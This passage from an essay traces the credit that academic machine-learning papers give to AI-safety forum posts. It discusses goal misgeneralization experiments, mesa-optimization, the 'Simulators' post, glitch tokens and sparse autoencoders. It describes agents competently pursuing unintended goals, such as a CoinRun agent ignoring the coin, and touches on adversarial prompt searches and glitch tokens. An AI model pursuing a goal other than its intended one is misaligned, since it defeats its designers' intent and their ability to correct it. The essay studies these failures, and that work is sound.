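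Their best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that Karl Cobbe and others described in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right without touching the obstacles, which kill it. The coin is the only source of reward. The game's makers wanted to test whether an agent trained on some levels can handle levels it hasn't seen.

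Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, with the coin always at the end of the level. They then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random reachable position. The agent still got past the obstacles and monsters, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, sometimes touching the coin by accident. Getting the coin and going to the end had earned the same rewards in training, and the agent had learned to go to the end.

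They repeated the training with the coin in a random place 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of the time. For each agent they counted separately how often it died or got stuck and how often it reached the end without the coin. These are the two failures in Mikulik's note. As misplaced coins became more common in training, the agents ran past the coin less often.

The 2022 version also examined what the agent had learned. The agent was trained with PPO, a common method that produces an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. On 950 images from the game, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor walked through and kept going all 114 times it got that far. The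 actor had apparently learned "move right" and the critic "reach the wall", and neither had learned much about coins.

The group also ran two maze experiments and tested Barnett's game. In the first maze experiment, the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and the agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. In the second, an agent trained to reach a yellow gem nearly always chose a yellow star over a red gem when tested. In Barnett's game, the agent needs a key to open each chest and earns a reward only for opening chests. It trained on mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. Sometimes it got stuck trying to pick up the key images in its own inventory display.

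Running to the end of the level might be a mindless habit, so the 2022 version also offered a formal test of whether behaviour is directed at a goal. The test compares two explanations of a path through a grid: an agent heading for a particular square, or a "device" that merely reacts to whatever is in front of it. The probability of the agent explanation was 0.9999 for a path that goes efficiently to where the goal used to be, and about 0.07 for a path that wanders at random. The researchers constructed these paths themselves, so they checked their definition without testing the CoinRun agent. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger settings.

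Other researchers have since used the game to look for ways to correct goal misgeneralization. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that keeps learning on the altered levels, where it gets no reward information, and ends up going for the coin.

### What the experimenters credited

In their 2021 preprint, Koch and colleagues called the mesa-optimization paper their main inspiration. They attributed the maze idea to Hubinger and the keys and chests to Barnett. The 2022 paper cites four Alignment Forum posts, including Mikulik's, along with LessWrong's page on mesa-optimization, the Arbital article and Christiano's 2016 blog post. It describes the mesa-optimization paper and Mikulik's note as "perhaps the first" to separate the two failures explicitly. Its only slip is dating Hubinger's maze post to 2020.

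Goal misgeneralization came from the forums, and the paper that introduced it at a major conference acknowledges this. Many of the people involved belonged to the same circle. Hubinger and Rohin Shah of DeepMind gave the project guidance. Shah's newsletter on alignment research had covered Mikulik's distinction on the forum in 2019. Dan Hendrycks, who complained in 2023 about the related work in Turner's post, commented on a draft. The group described its results in a forum post in June 2021.

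According to the paper's contributions statement, Jack Koch and Langosco independently proposed demonstrating the failure. Hubinger and Barnett had been suggesting such experiments on the forum since 2019, so the coincidence isn't surprising.

In the 2022 version, the group explains that it replaced "objective robustness" with "goal misgeneralization", a term from a then-forthcoming paper of Shah's. It made the change to avoid having two terms for one thing and to prevent confusion with the separate problem of a badly written reward.

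### A wider definition at DeepMind

Shah, Varma and colleagues published *Goal Misgeneralization* in October 2022. They wanted a definition that would work outside reinforcement learning (training by reward) and wouldn't require the model to contain a search. They say that a model is capable of a task if a little extra tuning makes it do the task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test conditions, the model is capable of the intended goal but behaves as if pursuing some other goal instead. The definition doesn't require the model to have a goal inside it or to want anything.

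They illustrate the problem with an assistant that learns to book flights from a customer's past choices. It scores each flight as follows and picks the highest:

score = *a* × cost + *b* × stops + *c* × (1 if the flight is at night)

Alice dislikes high prices, stops and night flights, so her true weights for them are *a* = −1, *b* = −5 and *c* = −3. In one past choice she took a non-stop night flight costing 7 units. The alternatives were a one-stop night flight costing 4 and a one-stop day flight costing 8. Her weights give these flights scores of −10, −12 and −13. But the weights *a* = 1, *b* = −5 and *c* = 2 also rank her choice first, with scores of 9, 1 and 3. An assistant that has learned this second set of weights reproduces Alice's choices in the training examples. But it will book an expensive night flight over a cheap day flight when both are non-stop.

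Repeating the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm gave the same result. The agent scored about as well when the coin was invisible, so it was evidently hitting coins by chance. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere.

They also found the problem in a system that wasn't designed to show it. An agent in a simulated 3D world had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed it and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it received its own falling reward as an input. They also gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion weights, ten worked dialogues in which the model asks for the values of two unknowns before it answers a sum. Given a sum with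 no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?"

Shah and colleagues credit the 2019 mesa-optimization preprint and the ICML paper with suggesting this route to unintended goals, but they don't cite Mikulik's note. Unfamiliarity with the forums can't explain the omission, since Shah wrote for them and the paper cites two other Alignment Forum posts. The paper also cites a 2020 DeepMind blog post that four of the co-authors wrote with Mikulik. But it is hard to see what anyone would have gained by leaving the note out, since Mikulik co-wrote the preprint and the ICML paper points readers to the note. Most likely Shah and colleagues thought citing those two papers was enough.

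Shah and colleagues treat mesa-optimization as one type of goal misgeneralization, while the ICML paper treats the two as separate phenomena that sometimes occur together, because a mesa-optimizer could have the right objective and pursue it by undesirable means.

### The same failure under academic names

For years, machine learning researchers had been describing models that learn the wrong thing. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and others trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using a set of pictures in which every wolf picture had snow in it. The classifier learned to answer "wolf" whenever there was snow. Other researchers found that a classifier trained on cows in Alpine pastures typically fails to recognise a cow on a beach.

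In 2020 Robert Geirhos and others gave this pattern a general name, shortcut learning, meaning that a model relies on features that work on the usual tests but fail in harder conditions. Later that year Alexander D'Amour and others wrote about underspecification. They argued that a standard training procedure can produce many models that score equally well in testing but behave differently in use, because the training data don't determine which one you get. This is essentially the explanation of the CoinRun result, since the training levels didn't determine whether the agent should pursue the coin or the end of the level.

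The closest academic relative may be *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, which Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine released in May 2019, just before the mesa-optimization preprint. They studied systems that learn to act by copying an expert. Suppose a system learns to drive from recordings that show the dashboard, including a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking well, so the system may learn to brake when the light is on instead of when a pedestrian is in the road. It then matches the recordings better than a system that can't see the dashboard, but drives worse.

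Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a goal from behaviour, already knew that several goals can explain the same behaviour equally well. Both the mesa-optimization preprint and the ICML paper cite Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh's 2016 analysis of this problem. Both also cite a 2018 preprint by Jan Leike, Krueger and others, which had already named the gap between the objective a system was trained on and the one it appears to pursue, calling it the "reward-result gap".

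### Did either side owe the other a citation?

The work on shortcuts and underspecification appeared after Mikulik's note, so borrowing was possible, but nothing about the work suggests it. It clearly grew out of the studies of wolves and cows, and it shares no coined terms with the forum posts. It also lacks the distinction that was new in them, because Mikulik was interested in whether a model fails while remaining competent, and Geirhos and D'Amour were interested only in whether it fails. De Haan's preprint came before either 2019 text, so it did not borrow from them.

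The opposite complaint, that safety writers renamed a known problem, has more merit. The 2019 preprint discusses meta-learning and inverse reinforcement learning but doesn't cite the studies of snow and cows. The ICML paper does much better, placing goal misgeneralization within the wider problem of coping with new conditions and citing both shortcut learning and underspecification. Shah and colleagues cite D'Amour's paper and reinterpret the wolf classifier as a case of goal misgeneralization, with "detect snow" as the wrong goal, but they don't cite the shortcut-learning paper. Neither the ICML paper nor Shah and colleagues cite the causal confusion paper. A referee could reasonably have asked both groups to cite it, since it concerns systems that act, not only systems that classify.

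Whether the omission matters depends on how much one thinks the idea of a goal adds. Koch and colleagues claimed "the first explicit empirical demonstrations" of the failure. If learning to detect snow counts as pursuing a wrong goal, Ribeiro's classifier had demonstrated the failure five years earlier, and the claim holds only because of the word "explicit". If a goal requires a series of actions directed at some outcome, the claim is more defensible. A car that fails to brake has made a mistake, while the CoinRun agent gets past every obstacle on its way to the wrong place. Safety researchers care about that difference because a system that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than one that merely breaks.

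### Whom recent papers cite

Papers from 2025 and 2026 generally take these ideas from the preprints and conference papers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and others, retells the coin experiment to explain why an AI might acquire a goal nobody chose. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governance, retells the coin, cheese and keys experiments. It cites its source only by a reference number, but its description of the test with agents and devices identifies the ICML paper. *The Veto Variable* (2026), on the incentives of an AI that humans can override, uses both terms and treats them as two separate ways an AI can end up with the wrong goal.

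| Work | Date | Whom it credits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* | February 2025 | Shah's paper for goal misgeneralization, Hubinger's for outer alignment |
| *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) | November 2025 | Langosco's paper for the split between capability and goal failures |
| *Institutional AI* | January 2026 | A numbered reference for goal misgeneralization, with no name in the text |
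| *The Veto Variable* | September 2026 | Langosco's and Shah's papers for goal misgeneralization, a numbered reference for mesa-optimization |

Some researchers now treat "goal misgeneralization" as an ordinary technical term. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls it "a phenomenon known as goal misgeneralization" and examines which training objectives allow it. Regret is the difference between the best reward an agent could have got on a level and the reward it got. An agent that ignores misplaced coins loses little average reward if levels with misplaced coins are rare, but its regret on those levels is large. The paper contains a proof that the failure can survive training that approximately maximises average reward, but not training that minimises the worst regret.

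*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* misplaces credit most clearly. It says Langosco and others "proposed a dichotomy" between the two failures in 2022, but Mikulik had published that dichotomy on the forum three years earlier, and Langosco's own paper cites him for it. All four papers in the table introduce the idea without naming Mikulik. They credit Langosco's ICML paper or Shah's, which are easier to find and look more like proper sources, so readers have to follow the references one step further to reach the forum.

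## Do less famous posts have a stronger claim?

Four less famous posts from 2021 to 2023 suggest that complaints about credit are no better founded for obscure ideas, even though an obscure forum post is easier to leave out of a reference list. The papers that most clearly drew on these posts give credit. The paper that looks most like an uncredited copy is by Jacob Andreas, who submitted it before the post appeared.

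### "Simulators" and agent models

On 2 September 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus, who worked at the AI safety company Conjecture, published a post called "Simulators". Safety researchers had usually pictured an advanced AI as an agent with a goal, but janus thought GPT models didn't fit that picture. janus compared a model to the laws of physics, which govern both people, who have goals, and rocks, which don't. In this view, the model is a simulator, and the characters and events in its text are "simulacra". A model trained only to predict can therefore simulate agents with any goals, which janus called the prediction orthogonality thesis.

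Three months later, Andreas (2022) made a similar proposal in *Language Models as Agent Models*. He claimed that a model predicting the next word sometimes builds a partial representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the text, and that this representation then affects what the model writes. He called this "agent simulation".

Andreas and janus both noticed that the people who wrote the training text disagree, so the model has no single viewpoint, although individual documents mostly do. Andreas demonstrated this with an artificial encyclopedia whose authors believe one set of statements (A), another set (B), or everything in both. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small network on them without author labels. When the network wrote its own articles, 31 percent were consistent with an A author, 33 percent with a B author, and the rest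 only with an author who believes everything. After five tokens, a simple probe of the network's activations identified the type of author with 98 percent accuracy.

Andreas could also control the network by setting its starting activations to the average for A articles, which made it write A statements 89 percent of the time. This method is close to the steering vectors that Turner's team described the following May, except that Andreas replaced the activations instead of adding to them.

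The two texts have different purposes. janus offered a vocabulary and argued at length against calling GPT an agent, an oracle or a tool. Andreas looked for evidence that models represent authors internally, and ended by discussing how to build agents that communicate intentionally.

Andreas cites no forum post. His theory of agents comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, and his evidence comes from experiments in earlier papers, one of which he co-wrote in 2021. In another, from 2017, Alec Radford and others trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single neuron that predicted with 92 percent accuracy whether a review was favourable. Fixing that neuron at a high or low value controlled the tone of the reviews the model wrote.

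The dates make borrowing very unlikely. Andreas published the paper through EMNLP, a conference on language processing, and thanked its reviewers. EMNLP's deadlines were 24 June 2022 for direct submissions and 24 July for papers that already had reviews from a shared reviewing system, both before janus's post. Andreas could have added a citation before the final version was due on 21 October, but conferences would treat two texts this close together as concurrent work. To borrow from the post, he would have had to see a draft of it or rewrite his main claims after the reviewers had accepted them, and there is no sign of either.

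The idea could also have come from GPT-3 itself, since anyone who used it in 2020 could see it write as a different person when the prompt changed. janus's post quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who shortly after GPT-3's release compared it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents. janus later remarked that the post mostly puts obvious and uncontroversial things into words. janus had an interest in claiming more than that, so the remark makes independent invention easier to believe.

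### A paper that did use "Simulators"

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) did draw on the post in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They propose two ways of thinking about a chatbot. In the simpler one, it plays a single character. In the other, it keeps a range of possible characters open and narrows the range as the conversation goes on.

They illustrate the second with the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object and sticks to it. A chatbot normally has no hidden place to store its choice, so it gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object, and then regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its answers. That wouldn't happen if it had settled on an object at the start.

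Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds cite janus both times they introduce the idea of many simultaneous simulacra. They also cite a LessWrong post by Cleo Nardo, and credit the picture of a branching "multiverse" of possible texts to a 2021 paper by Reynolds and McDonell. They don't cite janus for the simpler idea of role-play, although "Simulators" has a section on it, where janus argues that GPT role-plays with no player behind the mask. Shanahan and his colleagues reach much the same conclusion when they write that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down".

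Shanahan has since given fuller credit. On Imperial College London's *Large Language Models* page, he writes that the role-play angle "draws heavily on" janus's post.

The paper doesn't mention any joint work between janus and Shanahan's co-authors. It lists both co-authors at EleutherAI, an open-source research group whose founder, Connor Leahy, also co-founded Conjecture. They could easily have heard janus's ideas in person, but this matters little for credit because they cite the post.

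Later papers have nevertheless begun to cite the published paper instead of the post. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) uses "the simulacra and simulator framing" to explain its method and cites Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds as the source. Credit for Mikulik's note on goal misgeneralization shifted in the same way.

### Natural abstractions and Platonic representations

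John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, described the natural abstraction hypothesis on LessWrong in 2021. It starts from the fact that most details of a thing don't matter at a distance. A container of gas holds an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the room who wants to know whether it will burst needs only a few numbers, such as its temperature and pressure. In symbols,

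P(*Y* | *X*) ≈ P(*Y* | *f*(*X*))

Here *X* is everything about the gas, *Y* is what happens far away, and *f*(*X*) is the short summary. The formula means the summary predicts distant events about as well as the full details do. Wentworth's hypothesis has three parts: the physical world allows such summaries, people's everyday concepts are summaries of this kind, and many kinds of learning systems will arrive at roughly the same ones. If so, an AI will probably have a concept close to our "tree" without being taught it, which would make it easier to give the AI goals in human terms.

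*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, May 2024) proposed that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know real objects only by their shadows. Huh and colleagues treat pictures and sentences as two sets of shadows of the same events. Networks trained on either should therefore learn similar things about which events resemble each other or occur together, and the similarity should increase as the networks grow.

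Wentworth, like Huh and colleagues, argues that different learners converge because they learn about the same world. But Wentworth's claim is partly about physics and partly about human concepts, and doesn't require similarity to increase with size. Huh and colleagues compared networks by checking which items each network treats as similar. Two networks might both summarise a gas by temperature and pressure but arrange those numbers in unrelated ways, so they could look dissimilar on this measure even if Wentworth were right. Networks could also treat the same photographs as similar without having any concept that a person would recognise.

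The three-year gap leaves time for borrowing, but the idea they share is older than both. In 2015 Yixuan Li and others asked whether separately trained networks learn the same features. Philosophers have long discussed whether good concepts "carve nature at its joints", an image that also goes back to Plato. The references in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* include Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, Roger Shepard's 1980 work on mapping similarities, and a 2018 comparison of neural networks with brains. Whether they include Wentworth is unconfirmed, so this pair can't support a charge of omission. Even a confirmed omission would be weak evidence of borrowing, because many older works lead to the same idea.

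By 2026 researchers were arguing mainly with Huh and colleagues' version. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) defends a related claim about numerical representations in general and calls the Platonic version "unmotivated". One of its objections is that a probability distribution over events isn't a representation, so representations couldn't converge to one.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (ICML 2026) challenges the measurements. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), the ICML result suggests that some of the apparent agreement may come from accidental correlations, which can arise more easily as networks grow. The second paper also raises the disjunction problem from philosophy. If a detector responds to horses and also to cows on dark nights, its responses alone don't show whether it represents "horse" or "horse or cow on a dark night".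 Correlations between networks can't settle this either. Wentworth's third part has the same problem, because two systems whose summaries behave alike in every test so far may still have different concepts.

### Glitch tokens

The SolidGoldMagikarp post is the clearest example of forum work that later researchers built on openly. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins did the work at SERI-MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, and posted it on 5 February 2023, according to LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens* page. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) reported a set of tokens that caused a "previously undocumented failure mode" in GPT-2 and GPT-3. Many of them made GPT-3 give varying answers at a setting that should always produce the same one, and at least one reliably led the model to insult Watkins.

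Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) explain in *SolidGoldMagikarp II* that they found the tokens by accident while sorting GPT-2's and GPT-J's tokens into clusters by the numbers that represent them. They noticed that the same odd strings kept turning up near the centres of clusters, and that these strings were also close to the average of all the tokens.

Such tokens arise because developers can build a model's token list from one collection of text and train the model on another. A string that is common in the first collection gets a place on the list. If it hardly appears in the second, training barely adjusts the numbers that represent it, and the model's behaviour on it is unpredictable.

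The post also described a way to search for prompts that make a model produce a chosen word. A commenter pointed out that a 2019 academic paper on "universal adversarial triggers" had already searched for prompts automatically. Another reader looked at that paper and thought it didn't contain the strange tokens. The search method therefore had a clear academic precedent. The finding about the tokens looks newer, although the post cites some earlier work on odd strings.

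In *Fishing for Magikarp* (May 2024), Land and Bartolo turned the observation into a systematic search for glitch tokens, which they aimed to detect automatically in many models. They describe these as tokens that are on a model's list but nearly or fully absent from its training text. The title refers to the post's best-known token, which the abstract also names. The paper cites both posts by Rumbelow and Watkins, along with Fell's 2023 work on such tokens.

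The training programme counts 18 citations for the post, which it lists under Cooper and Watkins because Rumbelow also uses the surname Cooper. That seems low for a post with 679 points on LessWrong. Citation databases may miss some references to forum posts, and citations are harder to count accurately when an author uses two surnames.

### Sparse autoencoders

The history of sparse autoencoders is more complicated, because ideas passed between the forums and a company in both directions. Researchers would like to know what each neuron in a language model does, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In September 2022 a team at Anthropic published a study of small artificial networks that pointed to superposition as the cause. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons.

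In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at Conjecture, tried to recover those directions. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, named the Anthropic results as their motivation. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that takes in a list of activations *x*, converts it into a longer list of feature strengths *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, and uses those to rebuild *x*. Training makes the following quantity small:

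loss = (squared difference between *x* and the rebuilt *x*) + λ × (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The strengths can't be negative, and λ sets how heavily training penalises a large total strength. Suppose a model has two neurons and three features, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If the neurons' activations are (1, 0), the first feature alone at strength 1 reproduces them exactly. So does a mixture of strengths 2, 1 and 1, because the second and third features cancel half of the first. The total strength is 1 for the single feature and 4 for the mixture, so the penalty pushes training towards the single feature.

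Sharkey and colleagues tested this on artificial data whose true features they knew, and the simple method recovered those features. It struggled on real language models. They returned to the differences they had found between the artificial data and language models in *Minor sparse coding update*, a set of slides about work from January and February 2023. The new results were promising, but only for extremely small models.

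The first full paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, came out in September 2023. Cunningham and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders on a language model's activations and found features that each responded to one recognisable thing. They could also use these features to trace the model's behaviour on a particular task more precisely than other methods allowed. One section title, "Taking Features out of Superposition with Sparse Dictionary Learning", is nearly the title of the forum post. Sharkey is a co-author of the conference version (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), so the similarity needs no investigation.

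Anthropic's own paper appeared in October 2023, with Trenton Bricken as first author. The team trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion sets of activations from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. In discussing earlier work, they mention "interim reports" by researchers who investigated the approach "independently" in response to Anthropic's 2022 study, and say these reports led to the paper by Cunningham and colleagues.

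Sharkey's team worked independently of Anthropic's autoencoder project, but Bricken, the first author of Anthropic's paper, knew of the team's work from early on. The team thanked Bricken for comments on their 2022 report, and by the time other forum researchers repeated its artificial-data experiment in 2023, Bricken had repeated it too, at Anthropic. That doesn't make the Anthropic paper derivative, because the company had supplied the theory that prompted the report, and a team that wanted to undo superposition had an obvious older tool to try.

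That tool was dictionary learning, which describes data as combinations of a few items from a large set. Bruno Olshausen and David Field used it on photographs in 1996 and obtained features resembling those that cells in the brain's visual system respond to. In 2021, well before the forum report, Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Olshausen and Yann LeCun applied it to the activations of transformers. Anthropic's researchers said they were building on a significant amount of earlier work on it. If anyone is denied credit when later writers begin the story in 2022, it is probably these earlier researchers.

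The report has continued to receive credit more reliably than many forum posts. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) lists it beside the papers by Anthropic and by Cunningham and colleagues. In the 2025 paper's experiments, autoencoders received broadly similar quality scores on trained transformers and on ones with random weights, so a good score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned.

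### A candidate from 2026

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (September 2026) may be a new case of overlap with janus's work. Its title describes a pretrained model as a mixture of personas, which is close to the claim in "Simulators" that one model can produce many characters. Its references include the *Nature* version of the paper by Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds. If the idea came from there, it came from janus indirectly, through a paper that acknowledges janus.

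It is unconfirmed whether the 2026 paper also cites "Simulators", and the idea has other possible sources. The artificial encyclopedia that Andreas used was a mixture of author types. The 2026 paper's references also include *Generative agents*, by Joon Sung Park and others, which has "simulacra" in its subtitle. Park used that word in a paper title in August 2022, a few weeks before janus's post, so the source couldn't be identified from the word either.

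The table ranks the cases by the strength of the evidence that the later work drew on the post.

| Later work | Forum source | Evidence of descent | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Sharkey's 2022 report | Sharkey worked on both | Sharkey is a co-author |
| Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds | "Simulators" | Shanahan has said so publicly | Cite the post |
| Land and Bartolo | SolidGoldMagikarp posts | Shared name and direct citations | Cite both posts |
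| Anthropic's October 2023 paper | Sharkey's 2022 report | Bricken commented on the report, but Anthropic had its own route | Notes the interim reports |
| *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* | "Simulators" | Possible descent through Shanahan's paper | Cites Shanahan's paper; janus unconfirmed |
| Huh and colleagues | Natural abstraction hypothesis | A shared general idea with many older sources | Wentworth unconfirmed |
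| Andreas | "Simulators" | Submission deadlines fell before the post | Cites no forum post |

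## Why might a paper use a forum idea and not cite it?

Nobody seems to have counted how often machine learning papers cite LessWrong or Alignment Forum posts, or how often they use a post's idea without citing it. Neither rate can be estimated from the disputed cases, because people picked them for being disputed.

### A count that would work

The closest attempt, *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022), had a different purpose. It gathered 2,138 Alignment Forum posts, more than 28,000 LessWrong posts and 707 alignment papers from arXiv. It followed those papers' references only to other arXiv papers, so it didn't trace any references to forum posts.

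Such a count exists for some other blogs. Arrebola (2017), in *How do LSE blogs impact the academic sphere?*, searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for references to the London School of Economics blogs and found more than 800 articles and books that cited a post. Over 200 of them cited a single blog about research impact.

The source files that authors upload to arXiv would be a better place to look for forum citations, because they often include a machine-readable reference list. *Citing Less Critically* (2026), which compares the references people choose with those that language models generate, used such files to collect 132,913 citations from 1,746 papers at three language-processing conferences. It matched each citation to a bibliographic database by identifier or title, a step that would lose most forum posts. Counting forum citations would require searching the files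 directly for the two sites' web addresses. It would also require searching for post titles, since some references, such as the Harvard group's to Turner's steering post, give no address.

Counting omissions is harder, because someone has to decide which papers should have cited a post. One could start with posts that introduced something easy to recognise, such as the logit lens, and collect later papers that use it. Two readers would separately record whether each paper credits the post, a later paper or nobody, then do the same for arXiv preprints of similar age and prominence. If, to use invented figures, 30 percent of papers left out the post they had drawn on and 25 percent left out a comparable preprint, the idea's origin on a forum would probably explain few of the omissions. The readers could also write to each paper's authors and ask whether they had known about the post.

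### Posts that scholarly searches don't return

Google Scholar, Google's search engine for academic work, finds pages by crawling the web. It takes each page's title, author and date from hidden labels in the code, or guesses them if there are no labels.

When Leon Lang asked in January 2023 for a way to cite forum posts, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda said it would be easy to add a button that produces a ready-made reference, but hard to get posts into Google Scholar and the services built on citation data. He thought the button would be much less useful without that indexing. The pseudonymous writer gwern replied that indexing needed only a few labels, such as "citation_title" and "citation_author". He had copied a set from another writer's website and got his own site listed, though he wasn't sure which labels had worked.

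When LessWrong's staff were reviewing the forum's posts from 2018, they asked how to make some of them citable, and gwern told them that the site could generate citation labels from information it already held. An author replied that Google Scholar already listed at least one of his Alignment Forum posts, with no citations recorded. In the EA Forum thread *google scholar is now listing some ea forum posts*, the poster noticed that Google Scholar was getting titles wrong, and a contributor counted only about 48 listed pages. Labels would fix the titles, but posts would still appear under their authors' user names, which is awkward for names like nostalgebraist or janus.

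A former research consultant who summarised evidence for companies and governments said those summaries almost always excluded anything that Google Scholar and the publication archives didn't list. Another forum member saw no problem, because an ordinary web search on an AI safety topic brings up the forums first. Poor indexing therefore makes researchers more likely to miss a forum idea only if they search nothing but scholarly databases. It can't explain why someone who had read the post didn't cite it.

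### Two attempts to get onto arXiv

Forum authors can get around the indexing problem by turning a post into a preprint, and two attempts at this went very differently.

Scott Garrabrant of MIRI wrote a post categorizing the ways Goodhart's law works. The law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. David Manheim, who had discussed the subject with Garrabrant and written about it elsewhere, pushed to turn the post into a paper. Manheim estimated that he, Garrabrant and others spent about a hundred more hours extending the argument, drawing diagrams and polishing the text. He reported that the preprint received 7 citations in its first year and 50 more after that.

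Manheim gave this as a reason for others to do the same, but it isn't a controlled comparison. Nobody knows how many citations the post would have attracted alone, and the preprint contained material that the post lacked. The year before he made the comparison, he had also put two other forum projects on arXiv, including the preprint he wrote with Issa Rice, and Google had not yet recorded a citation for either.

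Nanda had less luck. In August 2022 he and Tom Lieberum posted an analysis of grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and much later starts getting new ones right. He printed the post to a PDF and sent it to arXiv, which rejected it. Dan Hendrycks blamed the formatting and wrote that an arXiv moderator apparently thought well of the content. Nanda was already paying someone about $200 to convert the post to LaTeX, the typesetting system that most machine learning papers use, but arXiv rejected that version too, without giving a reason. The work later became a paper at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences.

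arXiv's decisions follow no obvious consistent standard. Hendrycks advised keeping anything that took under 300 hours off arXiv, but Manheim thought Garrabrant's post had taken far less than that. arXiv had also accepted a paper that Manheim himself later called "poorly researched garbage". A forum member who blamed prejudice against independent researchers was right that getting a paper onto arXiv can be difficult, but Manheim listed no institution on the Goodhart paper and had no trouble. arXiv refused another forum author's long series on brain-like AI, and the author put it on OSF, a different archive.

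A post that arXiv refuses stays outside the places where academics usually look, so they are also less likely to know about it. Such refusals weaken the argument that forum authors who lose credit should have written a preprint, since Nanda tried twice to post one.

### Ideas in unfamiliar words

Even an author who searches for earlier work may miss a post that uses different words. Mikulik's note on goal misgeneralization is called "2-D Robustness", a phrase that someone looking for work on agents that learn the wrong goal is unlikely to search for.

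Some testimony suggests that the posts themselves, not just their titles, are hard to understand. One LessWrong member showed forum articles to people working in machine learning, who said they couldn't tell what the articles meant. A machine learning researcher with an academic background wrote that research on LessWrong often seemed even harder to follow than papers. Such readers could open a post that contained their idea and not recognize it.

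Kirchner and colleagues trained a classifier to separate 707 alignment papers from the other arXiv papers that those papers cited. On papers it had not seen, it scored an alignment paper higher than another AI paper about three times in four. It also generally classified Alignment Forum posts as alignment papers. Posts therefore seem to read much like alignment preprints, and both seem to differ more from the rest of machine learning than from each other. Kirchner and colleagues also found that theoretical work tends to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv. A researcher who runs experiments would have to recognise a theoretical idea stated in another field's terms, so the unfamiliar vocabulary makes ignorance a much more likely explanation for a missing citation than concealment.

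### Searches that stop at the edge of a field

Better indexing wouldn't solve everything, because academics also overlook indexed work. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) compares research on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, with older research on metrics for evaluating machine-written text. In 2025, 62.2 percent of citations in reward-model papers were to work less than two years old, compared with 46.8 percent in evaluation-metric papers. The researchers took this as a further sign that people were ignoring insights from before language models became popular. Some of the difference must come from how new reward modelling is, but a habit of citing work from the last two years would also exclude a 2020 forum post from a 2025 paper.

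Researchers can also miss a forum idea because none of their co-authors read the forum. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps co-authorship in AI safety and AI ethics, two fields that both want AI systems to be harmless. About 83 percent of collaborations stayed inside one field. If researchers in these two fields rarely work together, someone in neither field is even less likely to hear about a LessWrong post from a co-author.

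In Arrebola's interviews, several academics who had repeatedly cited LSE blogs said they read them only now and then, and most said they had found posts through Twitter or word of mouth. They probably would not have found the posts otherwise.

The contacts are probably getting rarer. An automated classification of papers accepted at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR linked five of the nine safety papers from 2019 to a known safety organisation or funder. For 2026, not yet including NeurIPS, it linked only 150 of 954. The method misses some links, but most new authors of safety papers evidently come from outside the community that produced the forums. A missing citation is therefore better evidence of ignorance of the forum idea in 2026 than it was in 2019, when the field was small and many of its members knew each other.

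In the LessWrong discussion about writing for academics, one participant thought forum authors needn't worry much about publishing, since good ideas would "trickle out" through people who work in both communities. He was probably right, but when an idea spreads that way, people can easily lose track of where it came from.

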